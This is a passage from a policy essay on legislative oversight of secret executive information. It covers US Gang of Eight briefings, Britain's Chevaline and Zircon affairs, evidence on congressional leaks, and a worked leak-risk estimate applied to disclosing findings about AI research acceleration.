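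Some members of the president's party objected. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, wrote that Congress "should have been informed about the operation earlier", according to The Daily Signal. Many Democrats argued that Trump had also needed Congress's permission. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, requires presidents to consult Congress whenever possible before sending forces into combat, and to report within 48 hours. On 8 January the Senate advanced a resolution to limit further attacks on Venezuela, with votes from several Republicans. Some of them withdrew their support after Rubio promised that no American troops would be on the ground there, according to Straight Arrow's *Rubio explains why Congress wasn't told about Maduro capture operation*.

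### Advance notice before the strikes of February 2026

Eight weeks after the Maduro raid, the same administration told the Gang of Eight about a much larger operation before it began. Rubio briefed them on Iran for an hour on 24 February. He phoned them before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and reached seven of the eight, according to OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). The armed services committees were told after the strikes had started.

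Rubio may have said little on the Tuesday about when or whether an attack would come, so the calls on the last night are the better test. The group included Warner and Himes, whom the White House had left out in June. Both condemned the war once it began, and Himes called it a "war of choice". Yet the attack went ahead, and nobody in the administration seems to have accused any of the eight of leaking it.

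Notice gave them little influence because Rubio was informing them of a decision already made. Warner complained that the president had gone ahead without asking Congress to authorise it. Murray (2026) reported in *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* that both chambers had voted by late June to end the conflict. In July, after a ceasefire of several months, Trump wrote to Congress that military action had restarted the week before.

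### When silence is easiest to defend

| Operation | Time in which officials could give notice | Gang of Eight members who heard beforehand | Known leak beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbottabad, May 2011 | Two days from the final order, almost five months from the first briefing | At least three | None |
| Iran, June 2025 | At least the 18-hour flight | Four Republicans, perhaps Schumer | None |
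| Caracas, January 2026 | Several days from late December | None | A military contractor, according to Rubio |
| Iran, February 2026 | Four days from the first briefing | All eight briefed, seven called on the last night | None |

Only the Abbottabad raid has a published estimate of how many officials knew. The other operations also needed planners, aircrews and support staff, so the number was probably in the hundreds for each. Eight legislators would have been a small addition to any of these groups. Four operations are too few to show that legislators never leak, but they don't support the claim that legislators are the main danger to secrecy.

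The case for not telling Congress in advance was strongest for the Caracas raid. With a warning, Maduro could have moved within an hour and his guards could have fired on the helicopters, so a leak might have killed people. Lives were also at risk in the strikes on Iran, but a nuclear plant can't be moved after a warning as a person can. Waiting to tell Congress also did less harm to oversight than it would have in a long programme, because the need for secrecy ended when the helicopters left.

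When an operation has a fixed date, Congress will soon know everything, so a president who says nothing for two days has hidden little. But a fixed date also weakens the argument for silence, because officials can call the Gang of Eight on the last evening, as Rubio did in February, when a leak has only hours to do damage. Without a date, as in Caracas, either legislators have to keep the secret for longer or the president has to keep it from them for longer. AI research has no night when an operation begins and the secret comes out, so this defence of silence applies poorly to it.

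Even the strongest argument for secrecy justifies withholding only the operational details. The commandos' lives depended on hiding the night, the route and the place where Maduro slept. The administration could have asked eight members of Congress in a closed room in December whether the United States should seize a foreign president by force, without revealing any of those details. A hint that such a raid was under discussion would still have helped Maduro, but by then he already had warning from months of American threats and strikes on boats.

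## Britain's Chevaline and Zircon projects: secret technology spending and Parliament

British ministers sit in Parliament, most of them in the elected House of Commons, whereas American presidents and their officials sit outside Congress. When only ministers know a secret, a few legislators already know it, but they are running the policy and their party usually has a majority in the Commons. Oversight in Britain therefore depends on whether anyone outside the government hears the secret, and what that person can do about it.

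British governments had hidden weapons programmes from Parliament before Chevaline and Zircon. In October 1946 two ministers objected that the country could not afford a plant to make uranium for an atomic bomb. In January 1947 a committee of ministers, which never met again, authorised work on the bomb in great secrecy, according to a chronology from the British Academy.

### The secret upgrade of Polaris

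In the 1970s Britain's main nuclear weapon was the Polaris missile, carried by four submarines. The Soviet Union had built missile defences around Moscow, so the Ministry of Defence developed a new front end for Polaris, code-named Chevaline. It could manoeuvre in space and carried devices to help the warheads get past the defences. Edward Heath's Conservative government went ahead with the project, and the Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it.

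Callaghan discussed nuclear weapons mainly with his foreign secretary, defence secretary and chancellor. *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a report by the anti-nuclear campaign group Scottish CND, describes doubts among them in 1977. Denis Healey, who ran the Treasury as chancellor, was unsure about spending more on Chevaline. David Owen, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain did not need to be able to destroy Moscow. If Owen was right, there was little reason to build Chevaline. But neither man could openly seek support in Parliament, and the spending continued.

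The secrecy also protected the government from its own party. Labour had told voters in October 1974 that it would not move to a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons, and many of its MPs would have thought Chevaline broke that promise. Callaghan had no secure majority, so a rebellion could have defeated the government in the Commons.

Parliament finally heard about Chevaline on 24 January 1980 from Francis Pym, the defence secretary in Margaret Thatcher's new Conservative government. According to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates, Pym put the cost at about £1,000 million and said the Commons had not debated nuclear weapons for 15 years. He also said he could not go into detail even to correct mistaken reports, so some word of the project had already got out.

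Ministers in the mid-1970s had some reason to fear that Soviet engineers would adapt Moscow's defences if they knew about Chevaline. But Pym described the system in outline more than two years before it entered service in the summer of 1982. That suggests the government could have disclosed its existence and cost earlier without revealing how it worked.

Parliament had voted money for Chevaline every year under a broad budget heading, much as Congress had for the atomic bomb. When a peer asked in May 1980 how much the government had spent each year, a minister refused to answer because the figures could reveal the project's timing and scope (Hansard, 1980). By then the government had spent most of the money. The cost estimate hardly changed afterwards, and a later answer in Hansard put it at £1,030 million, so any serious overspending must have happened before anyone outside the government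 could ask about it.

### What the ministry agreed to report

The Public Accounts Committee (PAC), a cross-party group of MPs that examines how the government has spent public money, investigated Chevaline and reported in the 1981–82 session. Robert Sheldon, a Labour MP who became its chairman in 1983, complained that successive governments had kept the Commons "totally in the dark" for over a decade (Hansard, 1987). As a Treasury minister, he had learned some of the ways defence ministers hid spending. They paid for large projects in small amounts, split the cost between budget headings, or moved invoices from one financial year to another.

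After Chevaline, the ministry agreed to send the committee a confidential statement of its major projects each year. Answers collected in Hansard's *Major Projects Expenditure* give the main terms as they stood in 1987:

- The statement listed projects that ministers had approved for full development or production, if they were expensive enough. The threshold was £250 million over a project's lifetime.
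- From 1983 it also noted projects still at the planning stage, known as project definition, once the ministry had spent more than £10 million on them and expected them to qualify later.
- If the ministry left out a project for reasons of national security, it had to tell the National Audit Office, which checks government accounts for Parliament. The head of that office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, would then decide when to tell the committee's chairman.

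Sheldon described £250 million as the original threshold, but a minister's answer in Hansard (1987) shows that the committee agreed to raise the threshold in 1986. By February 1987 the ministry had reported 48 projects costing more than £250 million, including nuclear ones. This was a large change, because Chevaline had shown that a government could hide such a project from every MP outside the government.

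The original agreement also included the exception for national security. According to a memorandum printed with the committee's Chevaline report, the government might have to keep some information even from the committee. The auditor would then expect to consult the chairman, who would have to ask questions alone on the committee's behalf. Sheldon defended this arrangement because he doubted he would otherwise hear about the most secret projects. He also thought somebody had to look at them. He said a contractor who knew the committee would never see a project was at "Liberty hall" and could charge more.

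### How Sheldon learned about Zircon

Zircon was a planned satellite that would intercept foreign communications for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. In 1986 Duncan Campbell, a journalist who specialised in official secrets, was making a BBC television series that included a programme about the satellite. In September the programme-makers asked Sheldon to take part. He had never heard of Zircon, and he withdrew when he discovered what the programme was about.

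The *Zircon* page on Campbell's website summarises his accusation that the government had failed to account to Parliament for half a billion pounds and had broken its promise to the PAC. Sheldon denied this after checking with the auditor. He said the ministry had spent money only on project definition and had not decided to go ahead, so it did not yet have to tell him.

A later answer makes that defence less convincing. On 2 March 1987 a defence minister told the Labour MP Ann Clwyd that the ministry had left Zircon out of its statement on national security grounds, and that it was the only project left out since 1982. Hansard (1987) also records that the ministry had told the National Audit Office about it. The ministry would not have needed to exclude Zircon if the project had been too small or too early to report, so it had probably passed the £10 million mark and belonged on the list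 of projects at the planning stage.

So the ministry may have technically complied with the agreement, but no MP outside the government learned anything from it. The auditor knew and could choose when to tell Sheldon, but had not told him. When Clwyd asked whether the ministry would propose telling the chairman about every excluded project in future, the minister answered only "No."

The dispute over the cost was harder to settle. Dale Campbell-Savours, a Labour member of the PAC, told the Commons that ministry officials had given people outside Parliament figures of several hundred million pounds. Hansard (1987) records that he asked the Speaker, who presides over the Commons, to make sure the ministry had not misled the auditor, and the Speaker agreed. If the ministry had misled him, the chairman would have learned nothing useful by asking the auditor.

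### The film that MPs could not watch

The BBC dropped the programme after GCHQ's director warned of serious damage to national security. On 21 January 1987 a High Court judge ordered Campbell not to disclose what he knew. The order did not cover the *New Statesman*, the magazine he wrote for, which published his article that week.

Some MPs had planned to show the film in a Commons room on 22 January. The attorney general asked the same judge to stop them, but the judge refused because the Commons regulates its own proceedings. The Speaker then banned the showing until MPs could debate it.

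On the same day, the foreign secretary briefed Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader, and some colleagues on Privy Council terms, a custom by which senior opposition politicians hear secrets in confidence. This was the closest British equivalent to a Gang of Eight briefing, but it came only once the secret was out. Kinnock accepted afterwards that the government had been right to try to stop publication, which suggests that ministers had less to fear from telling the opposition's leaders than one would assume from their earlier silence.

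In the debate on 27 January, the government asked the Commons to keep the ban for as long as the court order lasted. Tony Benn, a Labour MP, warned that future governments could then silence Parliament by going to court and citing national security. Benn said MPs had to know the general nature, purpose and cost of major defence projects, though they did not need technical details. Callaghan, who had kept Chevaline secret as prime minister, replied that Parliament could not always know everything. But he supported Benn's proposal to send the question to the Committee of Privileges, which considers the rights of MPs. The government gave way, though the ban continued in the meantime.

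The ban soon looked absurd, because MPs could read Campbell's article in the Commons library and by 30 January the government had decided not to stop showings of the film in Wales. One MP complained in Hansard (1987) that voters could watch a film their representatives could not see in the Commons. The court order, which had been the reason for the ban, had ended by 25 February. The BBC broadcast a version of the film in 1988.

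The PAC could not have leaked Zircon, because even its chairman had not known about it. GCHQ had started looking for Campbell's sources in the summer of 1986, according to Hansard (1987). But defenders of secrecy could fairly object that some MPs were ready to show the film after a court had accepted that it might damage national security. Other MPs were more cautious, including Archy Kirkwood, a Liberal who cancelled the room he had booked to show it.

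### The trouble with telling one chairman

The Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024) reviews the 1982 agreement and several later ones, and calls the procedures for sharing secrets "poorly codified". These procedures often let the government inform Parliament without consulting it. In the most sensitive cases, one or two people might receive a spoken briefing, with no record that it took place.

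The PAC's objections closely match Jay Rockefeller's complaint about the NSA's surveillance. The PAC added that a person briefed alone cannot follow a project over several years as a committee could, and that secret projects often suffer the same delays and failures as public ones.

The Public Accounts Committee (PAC) found two main gaps in Parliament's scrutiny of defence spending: nuclear weapons and special forces. The Ministry of Defence expected to spend £99.5 billion on its nuclear work over ten years, but published only a short annual report with little detail. It had also refused to tell the Commons Defence Committee more about special forces, although the American special operations command gives evidence to Congress. The PAC recommended a new committee to examine such spending, with help from the National Audit Office, and wanted it in place before the next election. UK Defence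 Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that the PAC was still asking for a way to examine nuclear spending in its later report on the ministry's 2024–25 accounts. That spending had reached £10.9 billion a year, or 18 percent of the defence budget.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

During the Zircon affair, some MPs wanted a standing group of senior politicians to examine secret projects. Cranley Onslow, a Conservative who had chaired the Defence Committee, saw no need for one. Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) by law in 1994 and strengthened it with the Justice and Security Act 2013. The committee's existence and membership are public, but it does most of its work in secret.

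Under the 2013 act the committee has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, each House appoints its own members, and the members choose their chair. Ministers cannot serve. The part of the Official Secrets Act that covers intelligence officers also covers the members, so disclosing what they learn can be a crime even if it does no damage.

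The government keeps a good deal of control over the committee. A minister may refuse to give it sensitive information on national security grounds, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work. In 2018 the committee cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of prisoners because the government would not let it interview the officers it wanted to question. It finished a report on Russia in 2019, but Boris Johnson did not clear it for publication before that year's election, and it appeared only in July 2020. The committee has also complained that its staff belong to the Cabinet Office, a department whose intelligence work it oversees.

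The members can still resist a prime minister. In 2020 they rejected Johnson's preferred chairman and elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis. The party promptly suspended Lewis from its group in Parliament.

### Routes for findings about AI

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) was not designed to oversee the AI Security Institute (AISI), which belongs to the science and technology department and is not an intelligence agency. If AISI learned from a company that AI had doubled the pace of research, the ISC would have a clear claim to the information only if an intelligence agency also received it.

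The encryption findings of 2026 are a better fit, because the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. But under the 2013 act, information from a foreign government is sensitive if that government does not agree to its disclosure. If the US government objected, a minister could therefore refuse to tell the committee, and British officials could then know an American secret that no British legislator outside the government was allowed to hear.

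The agreements that the PAC reviewed in 2024 would be little help, because they mostly concern public spending and financial risk. AISI could discover that a company's research was speeding up without itself starting any project large enough to report. The Commons committee that covers the science department could ask for AISI's unpublished results. Select committees have the power to send for papers, but if a department refuses, they have to seek the support of the whole Commons, where the government's MPs usually have the most votes.

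A committee can also ask a company directly for information, as one did when it requested the full METR report from Anthropic. The government can agree to share information it holds. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with the Commons business committee on sharing information about the screening of investments for security risks. A similar agreement could let a few MPs see AISI's unpublished findings without a new law, though ministers would have to consent.

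## How often Congress leaks or is spied on: counts, investigations and a worked estimate

Whether a committee in London or Washington should receive unpublished findings about AI depends partly on whether its members would keep them secret. British governments have shared sensitive information with so few MPs that the MPs' record shows little. The US Congress has a much longer record, which includes counts of press leaks, some notorious disclosures, and criminal investigations in which investigators searched legislators' phone and email records. This evidence doesn't directly measure how likely one more person is to reveal a particular secret, but it helps narrow the range of plausible estimates.

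### Counts of leaks to the press

The most useful count, and one of the oldest, covers the first six months of 1986. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the country's eight leading newspapers from that period and found 147 separate disclosures of classified information. It attributed 9 percent of them, about 13, to Congress. The committee never published the study, and the figures come from a July 1987 *Washington Post* article.

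A Senate committee had an interest in finding that most leaks came from elsewhere, and without the study nobody can check how it identified the sources. Reporters often describe a source vaguely or in a way that points to the wrong institution. The count also leaves out secrets that newspapers learned and chose not to print. Seven federal agencies kept their own tally and reported 144 unauthorized disclosures for all of 1986, about half the rate in the Senate committee's count. The agencies may have missed many leaks, or the committee may have counted some that the agencies would have considered harmless.

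Congress looks worse when disclosures are counted per person, because few people there know secrets. Thirteen disclosures in six months is about 26 a year. If members made all of them, that is 5 disclosures per 100 members per year, though staff must have made some. *US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*, a press article from the same period, reported that more than 4 million Americans had access to some government secret and that 125,000 to 185,000 were cleared for the most sensitive intelligence. If that smaller group made all the other disclosures, its rate was only about 0.2 per 100 people per year.

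That average is misleading too, because most cleared people never meet a reporter. In 1971, Max Frankel of *The New York Times* described secrets as passing between a small corps of reporters and "a few hundred American officials". In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42 percent of the current and former senior officials who replied, nearly all from the executive branch, said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press. Only half replied, and the question did not mention classified information. But if a few hundred senior officials produced most of the executive's leaks, each of them probably leaked more often than the average member of Congress.

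Newer figures are less informative about Congress. Between Donald Trump's inauguration and 25 May 2017, at least 125 news stories, about one a day, relied on leaked information potentially damaging to national security, according to a count by the majority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. The count does not show which branch the sources worked in, and Reason's *Do Americans Have a Right to Know If Their Government Is Incompetent?* objected that the staff gave little evidence of damage.

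Justice Department records have a similar gap. The Intercept (2021) reported that the CIA accounted for more than 64 percent of the leaks that agencies referred for criminal investigation, and the NSA for 15 percent. Those percentages show which agency's secrets leaked, but not who leaked them. A CIA secret could have reached a newspaper through the White House, a congressional committee or the CIA itself. Investigations seldom identify the source. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the FBI has told Congress that indictments in media leak cases are very hard to obtain.

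### What officials and legislators say about each other

Without good numbers, each branch has blamed the other. A departmental press officer told the political scientist Stephen Hess in the 1980s that "anything given to the Hill will be leaked". Senator Dave Durenberger, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, instead held executive officials largely responsible (Engelberg 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). In September 1986, he repeated the charge on a panel with William Casey, the CIA's director (Connell 1986, *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks*).

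In the Los Angeles Times' *Plugging the Torrent of Secrets* that year, a congressional overseer of intelligence blamed leaks on administration appointees so committed to their views that they would leak to win an internal argument. The administration had recently dismissed two of them, one from the State Department and one from the Pentagon. The dismissals are better evidence than the general accusation. Casey, who had complained to Reagan about leaks from both branches, was probably closer to the truth than those who blamed only one.

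A dispute over Panama in 1988 shows how hard it is to assign blame for even one leaked story. The *Washington Post* reported that Reagan had authorised covert action against the country's leader, Manuel Noriega. A senior White House aide told *Time* that this proved "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". The Senate committee's chairman and its senior Republican replied that reporters had questioned them before the committee was briefed, and accused the administration of setting them up. The newspaper's editors said they began pursuing the story after hearing of the briefing, then got it from sources in both branches.

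### Disclosures that came from Congress

Senator Edwin Johnson's television remark about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 was a blunder, but several later members acted deliberately because they thought the government was hiding misconduct. In 1974 Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat, read secret testimony about CIA operations against Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende. He described it in letters urging senior colleagues to investigate, and *The New York Times* published its substance that September. Harrington denied giving it to the newspaper, and the House ethics committee later dropped a complaint against him.

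In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, publicly announced that the CIA had paid a Guatemalan colonel linked to the killings of an American innkeeper and of a guerrilla married to an American lawyer. A State Department official had told him of the connection, so the disclosure began in the executive branch. The ethics committee found the House's secrecy rules unclear, so it did not punish Torricelli.

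Jim Wright's case is the most relevant to the Gang of Eight, because he belonged to it as Speaker of the House. In September 1988, Wright told reporters that CIA officials had testified to stirring up opposition in Nicaragua to provoke its government. *Classified Information*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists House remarks about the disclosure on seven days over the following month. A president deciding whether to brief the eight leaders can fairly cite Wright's public disclosure.

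Other leaks involved committee documents. In January 1976 the House voted not to publish the report of its own intelligence inquiry, led by Otis Pike, without the president's approval. Somebody gave a copy to the television reporter Daniel Schorr, who passed it to the *Village Voice*. Schorr refused to name his source, and a long House investigation failed to identify the person. Copies had also gone to the executive branch, so the leaker may not have worked for Congress.

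Eleven years later Patrick Leahy, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, showed a reporter an unclassified draft of the committee's report on the Iran arms sales, which the committee had voted not to release. Leahy gave up his seat on the committee. According to *Time*, several versions of the report were circulating early, and Durenberger, who had blamed the administration for leaks, had slipped the findings to Reagan. Lists of congressional leaks regularly include Leahy's case, though the draft was embarrassing rather than classified.

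The leak of June 2002 was more damaging. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, told a closed session of both intelligence committees about two messages the agency had intercepted on 10 September 2001 and translated two days later. One said "Tomorrow is zero hour". CNN reported the wording within hours, revealing to al-Qaeda that the NSA could read messages sent through that channel. The committees' leaders asked the FBI to investigate. Its agents suspected Richard Shelby, the Senate committee's senior Republican, who denied leaking. The Justice Department brought no charges, and the Senate's ethics committee closed its own inquiry in 2005.

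Congressional staff have also come under suspicion. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2006) reports that the House Intelligence Committee suspended an aide in October 2006 over the leak of a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment by all the agencies. It also notes that a CIA employee had lost a security clearance earlier that year over contacts with a reporter. The aide's suspension is evidence only that the aide was suspected.

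Clark (2011), in *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight*, reviewed the history of such disclosures and concluded that members were a greater danger than their staff. This fits their incentives, since an aide who leaks can lose a career, while a member may gain from the publicity. When an intelligence analyst reminded one member that the briefing she had just heard was classified, she replied, "Well, I'm declassifying it," and her staff had to talk her out of it. Barring staff from briefings, as presidents have often done with the Gang of Eight, therefore excludes the people who are less likely to leak.

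There were fewer than ten of these well-known cases in more than forty years. If the Senate's 1986 count was anywhere near right, Congress leaked more times than that in a typical six months, so these cases are a poor guide to how often members leak. They are better evidence of what members reveal. Most concerned policies that a legislator opposed or wanted to debate, and only the 2002 leak clearly exposed a method of collecting intelligence. A figure for how fast AI research is moving would be closer to the secrets legislators have been tempted to reveal than to a collection method.

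### The leak inquiries that began in 2017

When a leak follows a briefing, investigators may treat everyone who attended as a suspect. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2024) examined four investigations into stories that CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published in 2017. In two of the investigations, prosecutors used subpoenas and court orders to obtain the communications records of 2 members of Congress and 43 people who had been congressional staff. The records mostly showed who had contacted whom, not what they said.

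Both members were Democrats. The Intercept (2024) reported that Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, who both sat on the House Intelligence Committee, have acknowledged that the department sought their data. Of the staff, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 for Republicans and 2 in nonpartisan jobs. The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors had acted from political or retaliatory motives.

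Prosecutors had little against most of the staff beyond the fact that an agency or the department had given them access to the information for their work and a newspaper had printed it soon afterwards. The FBI sometimes had the wrong phone number or email address, and one request for a member's records returned details of the member's spouse and child. Department policy at the time did not require a senior official to approve any of this. Prosecutors obtained 40 court orders forbidding phone and internet companies to reveal the requests, and extended some for up to four years.

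Investigators looked much more closely at one former senior committee aide. A witness from the committee had named the aide as a likely source, and records showed contact with the reporters at the relevant time. Investigators obtained search warrants and read the aide's emails. After an interview, they decided that the aide had probably not leaked the information.

All four investigations are closed, and the department charged nobody with leaking in any of them. This doesn't clear Congress, since investigators didn't prove a case against anyone in the executive either. But it does show that little can be inferred from a leak that comes soon after a briefing, which was the basis for blaming Congress when the damage assessment on Iran leaked in June 2025. In the *New York Times* case, according to an agent who worked on it, nobody from Congress was among the possible suspects.

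The one conviction came from a separate inquiry that grew out of these. James Wolfe was the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security, responsible for protecting the documents it received. The FBI found he had been in extensive contact with a national security journalist. In October 2018 Wolfe pleaded guilty to lying to agents about his contacts with reporters, but prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information. The inquiry also sought the records of a Republican senator and two more staff.

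The Justice Department's inspector general warned that collecting records on so little evidence could discourage Congress from overseeing the executive, partly because the records can reveal which officials have complained to a committee. In September 2024 the department began requiring prosecutors to notify the attorney general before seeking such records. It still does not require them to try other methods first, though it does when they seek a journalist's records. A legislator who agrees to be briefed on an unreleased model therefore risks becoming a suspect if the same facts appear in a newspaper.

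### Spies and hackers

Espionage is harder to count than leaks, because spies don't publish what they learn. The best-documented spy among members of Congress is Samuel Dickstein, a New York Democrat whom Soviet intelligence paid in the late 1930s. Soviet files that became available in the 1990s suggest his handlers thought they got little for their money.

More recent spying attempts have mostly involved people around a member. In about 2013, while Dianne Feinstein chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, the FBI warned her that a driver in her California office was in contact with Chinese intelligence, and the driver left. A suspected Chinese agent, Christine Fang, helped raise money for Representative Eric Swalwell's 2014 campaign. He cut off contact after an FBI warning in 2015, and the House ethics committee later closed its inquiry without acting against him. No public evidence shows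 that the driver or Fang obtained classified information, but each got close to someone who had it.

Hackers have also entered congressional computers. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who criticised China's human rights record, said in 2008 that hackers traced to China had broken into his office's computers two years earlier. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese hackers had reached email systems used by staff of several House committees, including the intelligence committee. The CIA's inspector general also found, in 2014, that agency employees had improperly searched computers that Senate staff were using to study its interrogation programme.

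The known losses outside Congress are far worse. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI sold Moscow the names of American agents, several of whom the Soviets executed. In 2015 the government admitted that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. AI companies have lost secrets too. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than a thousand confidential files about AI computing while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

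This comparison favours Congress partly because spies target the places with the most secrets, and a committee that received companies' findings would become a better target. Congress's defences are uneven. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* explains that before House members can see classified information, they must swear not to disclose it, but senators take no such oath. The rules for staff are stricter. Each representative may have only two cleared aides, who cannot see the most sensitive intelligence, and cleared staff in both chambers must attend counterintelligence briefings. The Senate forbids anyone to discuss classified information on unsecured phone lines or send it from personal computers.

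If officials brief eight leaders aloud in a guarded room and take the papers away, hackers gain almost nothing new to attack. They could still learn from a member's ordinary email that a briefing took place, or what the member plans to ask next. Committees would need copies of company records to check what they hear, and giving them those copies creates a larger risk.

### An estimate of the added risk

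A simple formula can show how much a briefing adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each person who knows a secret has some small chance of leaking it in a year. Multiplying the number of people in each group by that group's yearly rate, and adding the results, gives the expected number of leaks. If people act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

*P* = 1 − exp(−(*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + …))

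where *n* is the number of people in a group, *r* is its yearly rate, and exp is the exponential function.

If 500 insiders at a company and an agency each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a year, the expected number of leaks is 0.5, so the chance of at least one is 39 percent. If a legislator is ten times as likely to leak, at 1 percent, briefing eight legislators adds 0.08 to the expected number and raises the chance to 44 percent. Briefing 42, roughly the combined membership of the two intelligence committees, raises it to 60 percent, and briefing all 535 raises it to over 99 percent.

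All these rates are assumptions. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumed yearly rates | No legislators | 8 | 42 | 535 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders 0.1%, legislators 1% | 39% | 44% | 60% | Over 99% |
| Insiders 0.1%, legislators 0.1% | 39% | 40% | 42% | 64% |
| Insiders 0.1%, legislators 5% | 39% | 59% | 93% | Over 99% |
| Insiders 0.02%, legislators 1% | 10% | 16% | 41% | Over 99% |
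| Insiders 0.5%, legislators 1% | 92% | 92% | 95% | Over 99% |

The insiders' rate largely determines whether the secret survives, but the danger of briefing eight legislators depends mainly on the legislators' own rate. As that rate rises from 0.1 to 5 percent, the risk the eight add rises from less than one percentage point to about 20. With 500 insiders at 0.1 percent, eight legislators add less than ten points if their rate is below about 2.3 percent. For 42 legislators the limit is about 0.4 percent, and it is much harder to be confident that their rate is that low. Telling all 535 is not safe at any plausible rate.

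The Senate's count gave an upper limit of 5 percent a year for the average member leaking any secret at all. A member of an intelligence committee knows dozens or hundreds of secrets, so the rate for any particular secret should be much lower, unless that secret is unusually tempting to reveal.

Some of the earlier cases allow a rough check. The seven leaders who knew about the atomic bomb kept the secret for about 9 person-years. The fifteen or so members told of the NSA's wiretapping before the press revealed it add perhaps 30, and the eighteen members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy add about 50 before Johnson spoke on television. That makes one known leak by a member in roughly 90 person-years, or about 1.1 percent per member per year.

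This is close to the assumed 1 percent, but it rests on a single leak. Standard statistical limits for one event in 90 person-years run from about 0.03 to 6 percent. At the bottom of that range, eight legislators add almost nothing to the 39 percent risk, and at the top they add 23 points. The sample is also not random, since it consists of famous secrets with good records. Some of these legislators may also have leaked without anyone finding out.

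The assumed rate for insiders may be too high. The wiretapping stayed out of the newspapers for four years while the number of people cleared to know about it grew into the thousands. If an average of 1,000 people knew during the first three years, before reporters learned of it, a rate of 0.1 percent would give the secret a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. If insiders are more discreet than the estimate assumes, legislators make up a larger share of the total risk. But the rate could easily be higher at AI companies, whose staff change jobs often and talk to friends at rival laboratories.

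The formula also leaves out how long the secret must last. Over one month instead of a year, the same rates give a risk of 4.1 percent without legislators and 4.7 percent with eight, so even fairly indiscreet leaders add little risk just before a raid. The formula treats a leak of the research speed-up factor the same as a leak of the method behind it, though the second could do far more damage.

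The estimate's most doubtful assumption is that people act independently. A briefing can make insiders more likely to leak by giving reporters a reason to call, or less likely if unhappy insiders complain to a committee instead, as Thomas Tamm says he tried to do before calling *The New York Times*. On the original figures, briefing the eight legislators would add no risk if it cut the insiders' yearly leak rate from 0.1 to 0.084 percent. For 42 legislators, the rate would have to fall to 0.016 percent.

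## How AI acceleration differs from the earlier secrets

The pace of a company's research is quite different from the date of a raid or the design of a bomb, though the leak estimate treats all secrets alike. A private company owns the information, the research has no planned end, and METR has already published a rough figure for the pace. Most of these differences make it easier to tell legislators, but a few support telling only the executive.

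### Companies can brief legislators themselves

The army ran the atomic bomb project and the NSA ran the wiretapping, so legislators who wanted to know more had to ask the people who were hiding it. AI companies, however, can brief any committee willing to hear them, as they did on hacking in April 2026. This loosens what Sagar calls the executive's "stranglehold" on information, and it is a reason to tell legislatures what the agencies learn. If a president keeps a company's findings from Congress, members may still hear them, but without the agencies' comments.

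But a company that wants more electricity or help against foreign spies has a reason to stress how fast its research is moving, and one that fears regulation has a reason to play it down. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress, says it helps to have a "broker" who can explain to legislators "what they're not being told". An agency could do part of that job, because it can compare several companies' figures with one another and with intelligence on China. A company that the NSA had asked to keep quiet might also not dare to brief a committee, because the executive can restrict a company's models within hours, as it did in June.

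Private ownership also removes the usual reason for telling Congress. Stimson briefed seven leaders in 1944, and Panetta briefed lawmakers in 2010, because each needed money from Congress. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so officials could follow the research for years without asking Congress for anything, though that doesn't make it more justified to keep Congress uninformed.

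A legislator could also profit from a commercial secret without leaking it, by buying the company's shares. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the law against insider trading covers members of Congress. It also covers executive officials, who face the same temptation, so the risk is a reason to restrict trading by everyone who attends a briefing.

### A secret with no end date

Research that goes on for years doesn't depend on surprise as a raid does, but it gives everyone who knows the secret more time to leak it. Under the same assumptions as before (500 insiders, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leaking per year, and eight legislators, each with a 1 percent chance), the chance of at least one leak over three years is 78 percent without the legislators and 82 percent with them. Insiders will probably reveal the secret even if legislators are never told, so secrecy can only delay its release.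 Defenders of executive-only disclosure can fairly answer that they want the delay, since a lead of a few months over China may matter a great deal.

Information also loses its sensitivity faster when research speeds up. If research moves at three times the ordinary pace, a six-month-old test result describes models that are 18 months of ordinary progress behind the newest ones. A company could therefore show a committee last year's records in detail while protecting this quarter's. The exception is any training method the company still uses, which a thief would want regardless of its age.

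### What a rival learns from a leak

With the encryption findings, just knowing that a weakness existed was valuable. The existence of AI acceleration is already public. METR's report shows that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and roughly by how much, but readers still have to work out how to achieve the same thing. Legislators can't leak what is already public, so this difference is a reason to tell them.

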